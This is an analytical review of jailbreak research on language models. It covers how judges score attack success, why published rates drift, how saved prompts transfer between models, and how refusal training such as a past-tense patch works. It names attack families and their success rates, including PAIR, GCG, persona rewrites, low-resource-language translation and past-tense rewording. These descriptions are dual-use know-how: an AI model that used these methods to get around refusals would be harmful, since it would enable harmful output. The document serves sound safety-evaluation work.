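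The "clean" queries used by Liu and colleagues may explain this. Each combines the question with a separate description, which they don't specify for the jailbreak tests. When they discuss Qwen, they treat a high plain score as a sign that developers had dealt with jailbreaks "in the wild", the usual term for handwritten prompts that people share online. If the description was such a prompt, GPT-3.5's rise from 71% to 98% would be the same change that Chu and colleagues observed when handwritten jailbreaks stopped working in February 2024. The paper's definition of a clean query goes against this reading. If the reading is nevertheless correct, the drop rate compares two kinds of jailbreak, and the study has no direct-request baseline.

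## Eleven attack methods re-scored on twelve models

Chu and colleagues gave their GPT-4 judge the same scoring instructions as Liu and colleagues. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that judging by these instructions counted many failed jailbreaks as successes. The paper introduced a stricter judge and used it to score eleven attack methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, ordered by release date.

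### Success rates on newer models

The test used 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories: harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Applying each of the eleven methods to every question produced 660 attacks. The methods include PAIR but not TAP, though the paper mentions TAP in its survey of attack types. Others include handwritten prompts, fictional framings, requests disguised as computer code, and two that spread a request over several messages.

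When a method needed a target model or a model to help write its prompts, Huang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o-mini. They seem to have sent the same 660 attacks to all twelve models. They do not state this outright, but their description of the twelve-model test refers back to that set. If they did reuse the set, PAIR's results on most of the models come from replaying prompts that were not refined against those models.

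Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly among models from the same family. Huang and colleagues conclude that safety training has improved. The published fixed-template attacks did become less effective, but PAIR's lower success rates may only mean that its saved prompts transferred poorly.

Attacks sometimes succeeded less often on small models than on large ones. Many of the attacks set complicated tasks, and the small models often gave incoherent or irrelevant replies, which the stricter judge counted as failed attacks. A more capable successor with the same safety training could therefore be easier to jailbreak. Confusion is less likely to explain the falling success rates on newer models, which generally follow complicated instructions better.

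### Semantic drift

Semantic drift occurs when an attack rewrites a request so much that it no longer asks for the same thing. For example, a loop might start with a request for a phishing email and end with a request for a staff leaflet about phishing. The target model would write the leaflet, which wouldn't help anyone carry out a phishing attack. A lenient judge would still record a success because the reply is cooperative and on topic.

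Disguised requests can have the same result. Huang and colleagues describe a programming task that concealed a request for a book promoting violence against a group. The model replied with general steps for writing a book, such as drafting chapters and seeking feedback, but nothing that promoted violence.

Their judge, also called JailMeter, tries to avoid this mistake by first discarding irrelevant text. It splits the reply into short passages and selects those that bear on the original question. Two further steps give the selection a relevance score s_rel and a conciseness score s_con, each between 0 and 1, which combine into

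quality = s_rel − β(1 − s_con)

where β sets the penalty for padding. JailMeter revises the selection until the quality stops rising or it reaches a fixed limit, then decides whether the selected passages completely answer the question. For the twelve-model test, Huang and colleagues used a cheaper version, a small Qwen model trained on 5,477 of JailMeter's judgments.

Some methods scored far below the rates in their original papers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to semantic drift in methods that restate, split up or repeatedly rewrite a request, a description that fits PAIR. However, if all twelve models received the same prompts, part of the gap could exist because the original papers used fresh attacks rather than replayed prompts.

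By contrast, Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks and got success rates close to the published ones. The two results are compatible because Fang and colleagues used each paper's own judge where they could. A judge that counted irrelevant replies as successes in the original study would do so again, so a close match is evidence that the code works but not that the published rate was correct.

### How a lenient judge distorts decay

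*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives a formula for the effect of a judge's errors:

measured success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the measured fall equals the true fall multiplied by (TPR − FPR). For example, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 40%, a true fall from 50% to 20% would be measured as a fall from 67.5% to 51%, which misses nearly half of the decline.

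The error rates probably differ, though, because models fail in different ways. A lenient judge usually recognises a plain refusal but may accept a reply that doesn't answer the request. In the next invented example, the judge accepts 90% of such replies.

| Invented results for 100 requests | Old model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 20 | 20 |
| Off-target replies | 50 | 10 |
| Refusals | 30 | 70 |
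| Successes, accurate judge | 20 | 20 |
| Successes, lenient judge | 65 | 29 |

The successor gives as many harmful answers as the old model, but the lenient judge records a fall of 36 percentage points. If the tester used the lenient judge for the old model and the accurate one for the successor, the recorded fall would be larger, from 65% to 20%.

Drift can also make saved prompts seem to keep working longer than they do. If a loop's judge wrongly accepts the phishing leaflet, the loop saves the prompt as a success. Later models should also answer it, since the request is harmless, and the same judge may keep recording successes. PAIR and TAP stayed fairly stable in Chu and colleagues' seven-month test. Drifted prompts may explain part of that stability, particularly for PAIR, which lacks TAP's filter for off-topic prompts.

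False successes affect fresh attacks more than single-try replays because repeated tries give the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly credit an attack with success on 39.5% of requests after 50 independent tries at each.

### 95% agreement and 24% precision

Chu and colleagues reported that their judge matched human labels on 94.84% of 640 randomly selected replies. Huang and colleagues tested the same judge instructions on a harder set. They sent their 660 attacks to GPT-4o-mini, removed replies that contained refusal phrases, and labelled the remaining 330 by hand. They counted a reply as a success only if it was a complete, clear and relevant answer to the original question.

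In the table, precision is the share of recorded successes that were real, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge recorded. The first column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Success rate it would report | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 22% | – | – |
| JailMeter | 22% | 93% | 95% |
| Chu and colleagues' instructions | 92% | 24% | 99% |
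| HarmBench's trained classifier | 35% | 53% | 85% |
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 69% | 26% |
| Llama Guard with a refusal filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |

StrongREJECT uses a language model to judge whether a reply is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. Llama Guard, which Chao and colleagues used for PAIR's 2024 transfer tables, missed all 73 successful jailbreaks here. Its accuracy was still 78% because most of the replies came from failed attempts.

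With Chu and colleagues' instructions, the judge recorded 72 of the 73 real successes but also accepted 233 of the 257 failures. Its precision was therefore 23.61%. (The paper's text gives 29.09%, which is the accuracy.)

Removing refusals explains only part of the gap between 29% accuracy and 95% agreement. If Huang and colleagues had kept the other 330 replies and the judge had correctly marked them all as failures, the judge's accuracy would have risen to about 65%. Its precision and recall would not have changed, because neither calculation counts correctly rejected refusals.

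A judge's agreement with human labels also depends on how many of the failed replies were something other than refusals. The labels from Chu and colleagues' judge differed from the human labels on about 33 of the 640 replies. If the judge had marked such failures as successes at the rate Huang and colleagues found, about 91%, the sample could have contained at most about 36 of them. These failures may have been much rarer among Chu and colleagues' attacks, or their annotators may have counted some as successes, since they did not require a complete answer.

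Chu and colleagues also used a different judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, while Huang and colleagues ran the instructions on GPT-4o-mini. A weaker judge model does not obviously explain the low precision, because the same instructions were more accurate on GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the harder set was not tried with GPT-4 Turbo, so the 24% precision shows that the instructions can fail badly, but not that three quarters of the successes Chu and colleagues recorded were false.

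The test favours JailMeter. Huang and colleagues report that all the annotators were also co-authors, so the labels follow the definition that JailMeter applies. Three annotators agreed well on a sample of 100 replies, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement). But Huang and colleagues also recommended GPT-4o-mini as JailMeter's underlying model after comparing four models on this same set. JailMeter's accuracy was 97% with GPT-4o-mini and 91% with GPT-4o.

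*JADES* (2025), a later paper led by the same researcher as Chu and colleagues' study, also warns that jailbreak replies easily mislead judges that assess a reply as a whole. It proposes scoring the parts of a reply separately.

### Judges' errors vary between models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, against 6,642 human ratings of model replies. The replies came from four open models given direct requests and four attacks, including PAIR. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges on average did only slightly better than chance.

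This sample was also unusually difficult because people rated only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals. Based on the counts, people seem to have rated about 22% of the replies as harmful, though the paper appears to swap the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.

The judges' accuracy depended on the attack, the topic and the model that wrote the reply. The differences between models are the most serious problem for measuring decay, because a judge that makes more mistakes on a successor model's replies can make robustness appear to change. JailMeter's small version was trained only on replies by Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o-mini, so its accuracy on newer models is uncertain.

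The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that, under a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

A strict judge is not necessarily more accurate, because it can miss real successes. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), three language models judged the same 596 human-labelled replies. Depending on the model, 81% to 94% of the successes it recorded were real, but it found only 6% to 65% of all the real ones.

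### PAIR's success rate under three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, shows how much PAIR's results depend on the judge. The researchers ran eight attacks on three open models, using 50 AdvBench requests. They then judged the responses with a keyword check for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions.

| Target | PAIR, keywords | PAIR, classifier | PAIR, Qwen3 judge | Direct request, Qwen3 judge |
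|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88% | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 44% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90% | 34% | 20% | 0% |

A tester who scored Vicuna with keywords and the newer Qwen3 8B with the Qwen3 judge would report a fall from 96% to 20%. With keywords for both models, the fall would be from 96% to 90%. With the Qwen3 judge for both, it would be from 34% to 20%, a difference that could be due to chance with only 50 requests.

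The keyword and Qwen3 scores differed most for attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across the three models, the success rate of these attacks was 96.0% by the keyword check and 2.7% by the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies, and 31 merely translated the request back into English. The keyword check counted these as successes because they contained no refusal.

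The true success rates may still be higher than those from the Qwen3 judge. In Huang and colleagues' test, a different judge model using StrongREJECT's instructions missed about three quarters of the real successes. The Qwen3 model also judged PAIR's attempts during the search, so PAIR's final score was not independent.

Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed a ranking. Against Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for DeepInception, a template that places the request in a fictional story. When the researchers cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one and gave DeepInception five tries instead of one, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%.

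### The same prompts with a different system prompt

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether ordinary system prompts affect how well saved jailbreaks work. They attacked seven open models without a persona, then sent the same jailbreak prompts to those models with each of five personality descriptions as the system prompt. The descriptions had nothing to do with safety, and the temperature stayed at zero.

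The largest change was on Llama 2 7B. LAA, the template with random search, succeeded on 2% of requests in the default setting and on 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. Fifteen role descriptions that users shared online, such as an English tutor or a data analyst, raised the rate to between 10% and 86%. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every request under all the personality descriptions.

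The system prompt could also change the comparison between two versions of Llama. These are the LAA success rates with each model's own saved prompts.

| Personality in the system prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 90% |
| Open | 84% | 82% |
| Conscientious | 76% | 86% |
| Extraverted | 80% | 38% |
| Agreeable | 72% | 52% |
| Neurotic | 72% | 72% |

In the default setting, the two versions look equally vulnerable. With the extraverted description, Llama 3.1 looks much more robust, although neither the weights nor the jailbreak prompts have changed.

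PAIR's saved prompts were less sensitive, with the biggest rise on Llama 2 13B, from 0% to 14%. At least one description raised PAIR's success rate on each of the seven models, but when five descriptions are tested on 50 requests, the best result will often beat the default by chance. More convincingly, all five descriptions raised the rate on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The size of the effect also depends on the requests. When Park and colleagues repeated the LAA test on JailbreakBench, Llama 2 7B refused everything in all six settings, and Llama 3.1 was more vulnerable than Llama 3 in every setting. These tests used a keyword judge. In a check of 100 replies, that judge had counted 53% of failed attacks as successes, compared with 5% for the GPT-4 judge used in the main tests. The 58% on Llama 2 therefore isn't a general estimate of a system prompt's effect, but it shows that testers can't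 ignore the system prompt.

### What a re-test must hold fixed

A replay should change only the target model. The requests, saved prompts, system prompt, sampling settings, maximum reply length and number of tries should stay the same. A fresh attack also needs the same attacker model, search judge, query limit and stopping rule.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends giving the direct-request baseline as many tries as the attack. If the attack gets five replies per request, the tester should also make the direct request five times, since a model that refuses once may answer on a later try.

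The final judge should use the same model version, instructions and success threshold. The same instructions can fail on a different model. When Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT's instructions on GPT-5.1, precision and recall both fell to zero. For long-term comparisons, a judge with public weights, such as JailbreakBench's, is safer. Using a different judge inside the refinement loop also helps, since the search may otherwise find prompts that exploit the final judge's mistakes.

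The tester should check even a fixed judge against human labels on replies from both models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying each measured success rate by the judge's precision. Suppose the judge records a success rate of 60% on the old model, with 80% precision, and 40% on the successor, with 40% precision. The corrected rates are 48% and 16%, so the fall grows from 20 percentage points to 32. This correction leaves out successes that the judge missed, so the tester should also label some of the replies the judge rejected.

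Labellers need a precise definition of success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial compliance as harmful, while JailMeter requires a complete answer, so the same reply can be a success in one study and a failure in the other. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that their evaluation systems lacked criteria specific to each question.

Even after a provider has retired a model, a tester can use the same judge to score the model's old replies stored in JailbreakBench and its successor's replies. Re-scoring can identify saved prompts that never produced a real answer, but it can't show how the retired model would have replied under a different system prompt.

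## What predicts whether a prompt works on another model

Even with the same judge and settings, saved prompts transfer well between some models and badly between others. Chao and colleagues suggested that readable prompts exploit weaknesses shared by models with similar training data, but they did not measure how alike the models were. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) tested this kind of explanation on 20 open models in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They concluded that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it is strong on the source model and if the two models process harmless prompts similarly.

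The 20 models, all from 2024, belong to the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and have between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues combined 313 harmful requests and 33 jailbreak strategies from the StrongREJECT benchmark into 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, which produced about two million replies. GPT-4o-mini, following StrongREJECT's instructions, scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful).

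### Prompt strength and model similarity

The first version of the paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), defines a prompt's strength on a model as its average score over the ten replies:

strength = (1/10) Σ JUDGE(p, r_j)

Here p is the original harmful request and r_1 to r_10 are the replies to its jailbreak version. A prompt counts as a success on the target if at least one of its ten replies scores 0.5 or higher.

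To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave each model the same 10,000 harmless instructions. They recorded the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading, at the end of each instruction and four fifths of the way through the network. For every instruction, they then found the 100 others with the closest activations in the same model. If G_1 and G_2 are the sets of links between neighbouring instructions in two models, then

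similarity = |G_1 ∩ G_2| / |G_1 ∪ G_2|

If two models shared 50 of the 100 neighbours of every instruction, their similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33. The measure compares only which instructions are neighbours, so it works for models of different sizes. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. For each pair of models, they calculated the AUROC with each model as the source and averaged the two values.

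The average AUROCs ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 and tended to be higher for more similar models. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. In a recorded talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose.

The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large. They form 15 distinct pairs, four of which match models from the same family. Models from the same family were generally more similar, so some of the correlation may come from other things they share, such as their safety training.

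### A high AUROC can accompany a low transfer rate

The AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on another, and it can be high even when few prompts transfer. Suppose 100 prompts work on an old model and only the ten strongest also work on its successor. The AUROC is then a perfect 1, but the replay rate is 10%. The correlation with similarity therefore shows that when models are similar, the prompts that transfer tend to be the strong ones, but it doesn't show that similar models share most of their jailbreaks.

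Averaging the two directions also hides differences that matter for transfer decay. In Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, prompts from GPT-4 worked on Vicuna far more often than prompts from Vicuna worked on GPT-4. A tester with an archive of old prompts only needs to know how well prompts transfer from the old model to the new one.

The finding about strength suggests that a tester could predict which prompts in an archive will still work on another model. To do so, the tester would need to know how often each prompt works, which a single success doesn't establish. PAIR stops at the first prompt its judge accepts, and that prompt may work nine times in ten or one time in ten.

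### Attacks that resemble PAIR's output

PAIR is one of the 33 strategies in the experiment. Several others also have a language model rewrite the request as ordinary prose, for example by appealing to an expert's authority or claiming an educational purpose. Angell groups these with PAIR as "persona-based" attacks and says they are probably the most successful type.

Persona-style prompts transferred far more often than ciphers, which encode the request or remove its vowels. Angell and colleagues suggest that natural-language prompts exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. Some of the difference may instead arise because models fail to decode the request. In an example from Angell's talk, a model misread a request with its vowels removed and gave harmless advice about connecting to another computer.

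The PAIR prompts in this experiment came with the benchmark. Angell and colleagues used the same prompts on all 20 models instead of running the loop against each one, so "transfer" here means that the same fixed prompt works on two models. Prompts that a loop has refined against one model may depend more on that model's peculiarities and transfer less well.

### Training one model to resemble another

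Similarity and transfer could be correlated because both depend on something else. To test this, Angell and colleagues made three pairs of models more alike through distillation, then measured transfer again. In each pair, they trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from another family.

1. The teacher answered about 52,000 harmless instructions.
2. The student, before training, produced 5,120 refusals of plainly harmful requests.
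3. The student trained once through both sets of replies. The teacher never saw the harmful requests.
4. Angell and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks that were strong on the student now worked more often on the teacher.

The refusals kept the student's safety training from breaking down. According to Angell, a student trained without them stops refusing. (The talk gives about 5,000 harmless replies and 500 refusals, a tenth of the numbers in the paper.)

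The students became more like their teachers. Similarity between Gemma 2 27B and its student, Qwen2.5 14B, rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and it rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Most of the increase came early in training. Distillation between two Llama models barely changed their similarity.

Transfer from student to teacher rose in all three pairs. Angell described the gains on the fixed set of prompts as somewhat marginal, though they were larger for the largest pair. Angell and colleagues also ran GCG against each student before and after training. The new strings transferred better from the trained students, by a little in the smallest pair and by roughly half or more in the larger ones.

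The rise in transfer rate with the fixed prompts is less direct evidence than it appears. The prompts and the teacher stayed the same, so the teacher was no easier to jailbreak than before. The transfer rate is calculated only from prompts that are strong on the student, and training changed which prompts those were. If the student learned to resist prompts that the teacher already resisted, those prompts would drop out of the calculation and the transfer rate would rise.

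The handwritten prompt AIM worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B but poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was distilled from Llama, it began refusing the prompt. That fits the idea that the student inherited its teacher's strengths and weaknesses, but the 5,120 refusals in the training data might also have made it more cautious. Training another student on the same refusals and on harmless replies from a different teacher would help separate these explanations.

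The GCG result is stronger because it involved new attacks. But for the trained students, GCG's target reply came from a model that had learned to write like the teacher. The strings may have transferred better partly because they were optimized to produce an answer in the teacher's style.

Even a well-controlled version of Angell and colleagues' experiment would change two things at once, because distillation can pass on a teacher's willingness to comply as well as its way of representing text. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) steered two teacher models towards undesirable behaviour and trained students only on the teachers' harmless replies. The students still picked up some of the undesirable behaviour, as measured on JailbreakBench's requests.

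The first version of the paper says that greater similarity "causally improves" transfer. The abstract of the 2026 version uses the weaker phrase "systematically increases", which fits the evidence better. The experiment shows that training one model on another's harmless replies can improve transfer between them, but it does not show that similarity is the reason.

### Closed models

The distillation experiment imitates an attack on a closed model, in which an attacker could collect harmless replies from a commercial service and train an open model on them. However, the teachers were all open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Only the provider can calculate the similarity score for a closed model, because it requires the model's internal activations.

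Closed products may also have separate classifiers that block a prompt even when the underlying models share the weakness it exploits. Angell and colleagues recommend such external safeguards, partly because developers can upgrade them without retraining the model.

Two other studies give some support to an explanation based on internal representations, but neither tested prompts refined by an attacker model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks applied directly to a language model's internal activations could jailbreak that model but did not transfer to others. In models that also process images, such attacks could transfer when the models' internal representations were sufficiently aligned. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026) found three statistical properties that correlate strongly with whether nonsense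 suffixes like GCG's transfer.

### How a single reply can create apparent decay

Angell and colleagues also showed that a single reply can be an unreliable test of a prompt. They scored ten replies to each prompt and calculated the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Most prompts had no gap, often presumably because they failed every time. Nearly one in five ranged from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success), and about a quarter had a gap of at least 0.75.

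The share of unstable prompts could be even higher in an archive, because archives exclude prompts that always fail. This invented example shows how unstable prompts affect a replay. A tester tries 100 prompts once each on a model, saves those that work and replays them once on the same model.

| Type of prompt | Number tried | Chance of success per try | Expected number saved | Expected successes on replay |
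|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 30 | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| Unstable | 40 | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| Ineffective | 30 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | – | 50 | 40 |

Of the saved prompts, 80% work when replayed, so the tester would see a 20% fall even though the model hasn't changed. The half of the unstable prompts that were saved worked by chance the first time, and only half of those work again.

An attacker loop can make this problem worse because it tries many prompts and stops at the first success. If every candidate prompt had an independent 5% chance of working, a loop with 60 attempts would succeed on about 95% of requests, but each saved prompt would still have only a 5% chance of working again. This is an extreme case, because real loops find better prompts as they go. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. Angell and colleagues cite evidence that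 two early versions of GPT-4 gave varying replies even at that setting.

A prompt can also seem less effective on a newer model because the tester tried it fewer times. A prompt that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If a tester gave the old model ten tries and its successor one, the expected success rate would fall from 89% to 20% even if the prompt worked equally well on both.

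Using ten tries for both models avoids that mistake but can hide a real improvement. If a prompt's chance of success falls from 80% to 30% per try, its chance of working at least once in ten tries falls only from nearly 100% to 97%. A tester should report both the average success rate over all the replies and whether any succeeded.

### Would a lightly updated successor inherit more weaknesses?

If similar models share weaknesses, a successor made by lightly updating an old model should inherit more of them than one trained from scratch. A light update starts from the old model's weights and probably leaves most of its representations intact. This prediction is an inference from Angell and colleagues' results, as they did not compare the two kinds of successor.

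*One Leak Away* (2025) provides some direct support. It studied models fine-tuned (trained further) from the same parent. A simple classifier used the parent's internal activations to predict whether a jailbreak would carry over to a descendant left out of the classifier's training. For descendants of Llama 2 7B, the predictions were right about 75% of the time or more. The parent's activations therefore contained information about inherited weaknesses, but the accuracy alone doesn't show how many prompts carried over or whether fewer would have worked on a newly trained model.

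The main objection, raised by a listener at Angell's talk, was that a Llama model would have almost identical representations of harmless prompts before and after refusal training, but would refuse very differently. Angell accepted that someone could construct such a counterexample. Angell and colleagues used harmless instructions so that the similarity score would not depend on refusal mechanisms, but this also means the score could miss the change a safety update makes.

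Prompts that TAP refined against Vicuna failed on Llama 2, a close relative with far more safety training. A light update aimed at refusals could therefore stop more old prompts than a complete retraining with little focus on safety.

The version-by-version results for GPT, Llama and Qwen can't settle whether related models behave alike, because Liu and colleagues don't say clearly whether they replayed old prompts. Two studies from May 2026 offer further evidence.

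### Behaviour as a better guide than the provider

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared 82 models from 24 providers by their replies to the same prompts. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and placed models with similar replies close together on a map. Because this method needs only the models' replies, it also works on closed models, unlike Angell and colleagues' measure.

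Helm and colleagues tested the map on 2,622 prompts, most of them harmful, from a collection of multi-message attacks, sending only the final message of each. They predicted a model's overall attack success rate from the rates of its neighbours on the map and from its own replies to a few of the prompts. With five prompts, this combined prediction was more accurate than using the average attack success rate of other models from the same provider. A map built from replies to harmless prompts also predicted susceptibility, about as well as one based on a typical harmful category. This agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding that a model's handling of harmless text gives some information about its weaknesses.

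Helm and colleagues predicted how easy a model is to jailbreak overall, not whether a particular saved prompt will work on it. Two models can have the same overall jailbreak success rate but be vulnerable to entirely different prompts.

Helm and colleagues did test whether defences transfer between models. Each defence was an example of an attack and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. They chose the best example for one model and used it on others. Defences from the nearest model on the map reduced attack success by 32.7 percentage points on average, compared with 28.6 for defences from a random model by the same provider. The nearest model's defence did better on 14 of 30 targets, worse on eight and equally well on eight.

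Those rates come from a keyword judge, which looks for refusal phrases. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the two reductions were much closer, at 22.1 and 21.2 points. Choosing a model from the same provider was also no better than choosing one at random, according to the keyword judge.

This is evidence against using the provider's name to judge how closely models are related, but it is only a weak test of whether jailbreaks still work on a model's successors. A company may sell models that were trained separately, or a model fine-tuned from a competitor's. Also, a defence that transfers poorly doesn't show that attacks would too.

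Helm and colleagues' test of system prompts casts more doubt on the inference about successors. They ran Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system prompts, and the success rate of attacks on it ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. All 100 configurations had the same weights, so they were more closely related than any two versions of a model could be. As in Park and colleagues' experiments, a change in the system prompt could matter more than a close relationship between models.

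### Transfer from large models to small ones

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, did replay individual prompts. They used PAIR, GCG and AutoDAN, another automated attack, to generate about 30,000 prompts against Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and Phi-3-medium, then sent them to six small models. These included Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, newer models from the Llama and Qwen families.

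Cai and colleagues single out OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M as the models to which jailbreaks transferred particularly well. OPT is an older series from Meta, and neither model belongs to the same family as any of the three large ones. If family relationships determined transfer, the two small models with larger relatives should have been the most vulnerable to prompts from those relatives.

This doesn't refute the inference, because the small models differed in size and safety training as well as family. OPT-125M may simply have been easy to jailbreak, as Vicuna was in the earlier tables. Llama 3.2 1B is also not a light update of Llama 3 70B, despite the shared name.

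The scoring may also have favoured the smallest models. Llama Guard 2 labelled replies as safe or unsafe, but a reply can be unsafe without answering the request. In one example that Cai and colleagues present as a transfer, OPT-125M responds to a request about automating hate speech with a confused remark about a robot trying to kill someone. A judge such as JailMeter would probably count that as a failed jailbreak.

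Cai and colleagues also collected 20 replies to each GCG prompt and found that many prompts produced some unsafe replies, but far fewer than 20. Benign prompts almost never produced any, so Cai and colleagues built a filter that tries each prompt on a small model first and blocks it if more than 15% of the replies are unsafe.

Cai and colleagues found that increasing the number of replies from 1 to 35 had little effect on their transfer rate. This is compatible with the calculation for repeated tries, because their rate is an average over all replies. More replies make that average more precise but shouldn't systematically raise it, whereas the chance of at least one success grows with every try.

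The two May 2026 studies therefore do not clearly support the idea that lightly updated successors inherit more weaknesses, and neither tests it fairly. A better experiment would try one old model's jailbreak prompts on two successors, one lightly updated and one newly trained, that are equally hard to jailbreak with fresh attacks. It would use the same system prompt for both and collect several replies per prompt. If more of the old prompts worked on the updated successor, inheritance would be the likely reason.

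## Telling a patch from a deeper gain

Outsiders rarely learn what a company changed when it updates a model, so they have to infer from test results whether the update blocked some old prompts or made the model harder to attack in general. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025) avoided this problem by changing a model themselves and measuring the effect.

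Researchers found that many models would answer a harmful request once it was reworded in the past tense. With up to 20 rewordings per request, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 version 0125 to refuse such requests.

### A patch for one style of rewording

The training data contained 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 JailbreakBench requests, each paired with a refusal. To stop the model from refusing everything, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added about 900 to 19,000 ordinary conversations, so refusals made up 30% to 2% of the total. They tested each resulting model on the other 50 requests, again with up to 20 rewordings per request.

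| Share of refusals in training | Past-tense success, GPT-4 judge | Past-tense success, Llama 3 judge | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

At a 5% share, the attack stopped working, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on sensitive topics. At 2%, it refused few harmless requests, but the attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time. The harmless requests were apparently not in the past tense, so the cost to someone asking an innocent question about history could be higher. (The first row seems to cover all 100 requests, since 47% of 50 isn't a whole number, but the falls are far too large for this to matter.)

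The patch worked on requests that were not in the training data, so the model had learned to refuse a style of request and not just particular prompts. Such a patch can lower the success rate of fresh attacks, which was the sign of a deeper gain in the invented example of successors A and B. Fresh attacks can reveal a narrow fix only if they aren't limited to the style it covers. If the tester had tried only past-tense rewordings, the patched GPT-3.5 would have looked like successor B, even if every other kind of attack still worked.

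Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test other attacks on the patched models, not even future-tense rewordings, which had worked on 25% of requests to the original GPT-3.5. The extra refusals of harmless requests suggest that the training made the model more likely to refuse requests in general, so the training may have stopped some other attacks too.

R2D2 is an open model that its developers trained against attack strings generated by GCG. Requests reworded in the past tense succeeded 98% of the time on R2D2, compared with 23% for direct requests. Nasr and colleagues draw a similar lesson from image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks fails quickly against new ones. Even training that keeps generating attacks protects only against the kinds it generates.

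GPT-4o shows the same pattern, though OpenAI has not said what it changed. As scored by the Llama 3 judge, GCG strings from the JailbreakBench archive worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Past-tense rewordings worked on 47% for GPT-3.5 and 65% for GPT-4o. A tester who only replayed the GCG strings would have reported that GPT-4o was almost immune, when it was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to the newer attack. The two attacks were allowed different numbers of tries, but each had the same number on both models.

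### Recognition or judgement

If saved prompts mostly fail on a newer model, that result alone can't show why. The model may have learned to recognise familiar jailbreaks, or it may have become better at identifying what a request is for, so that an old trick fails even if the developer never trained against it. Input and output filters could also cause the failures, as could training data that happened to include published prompts.

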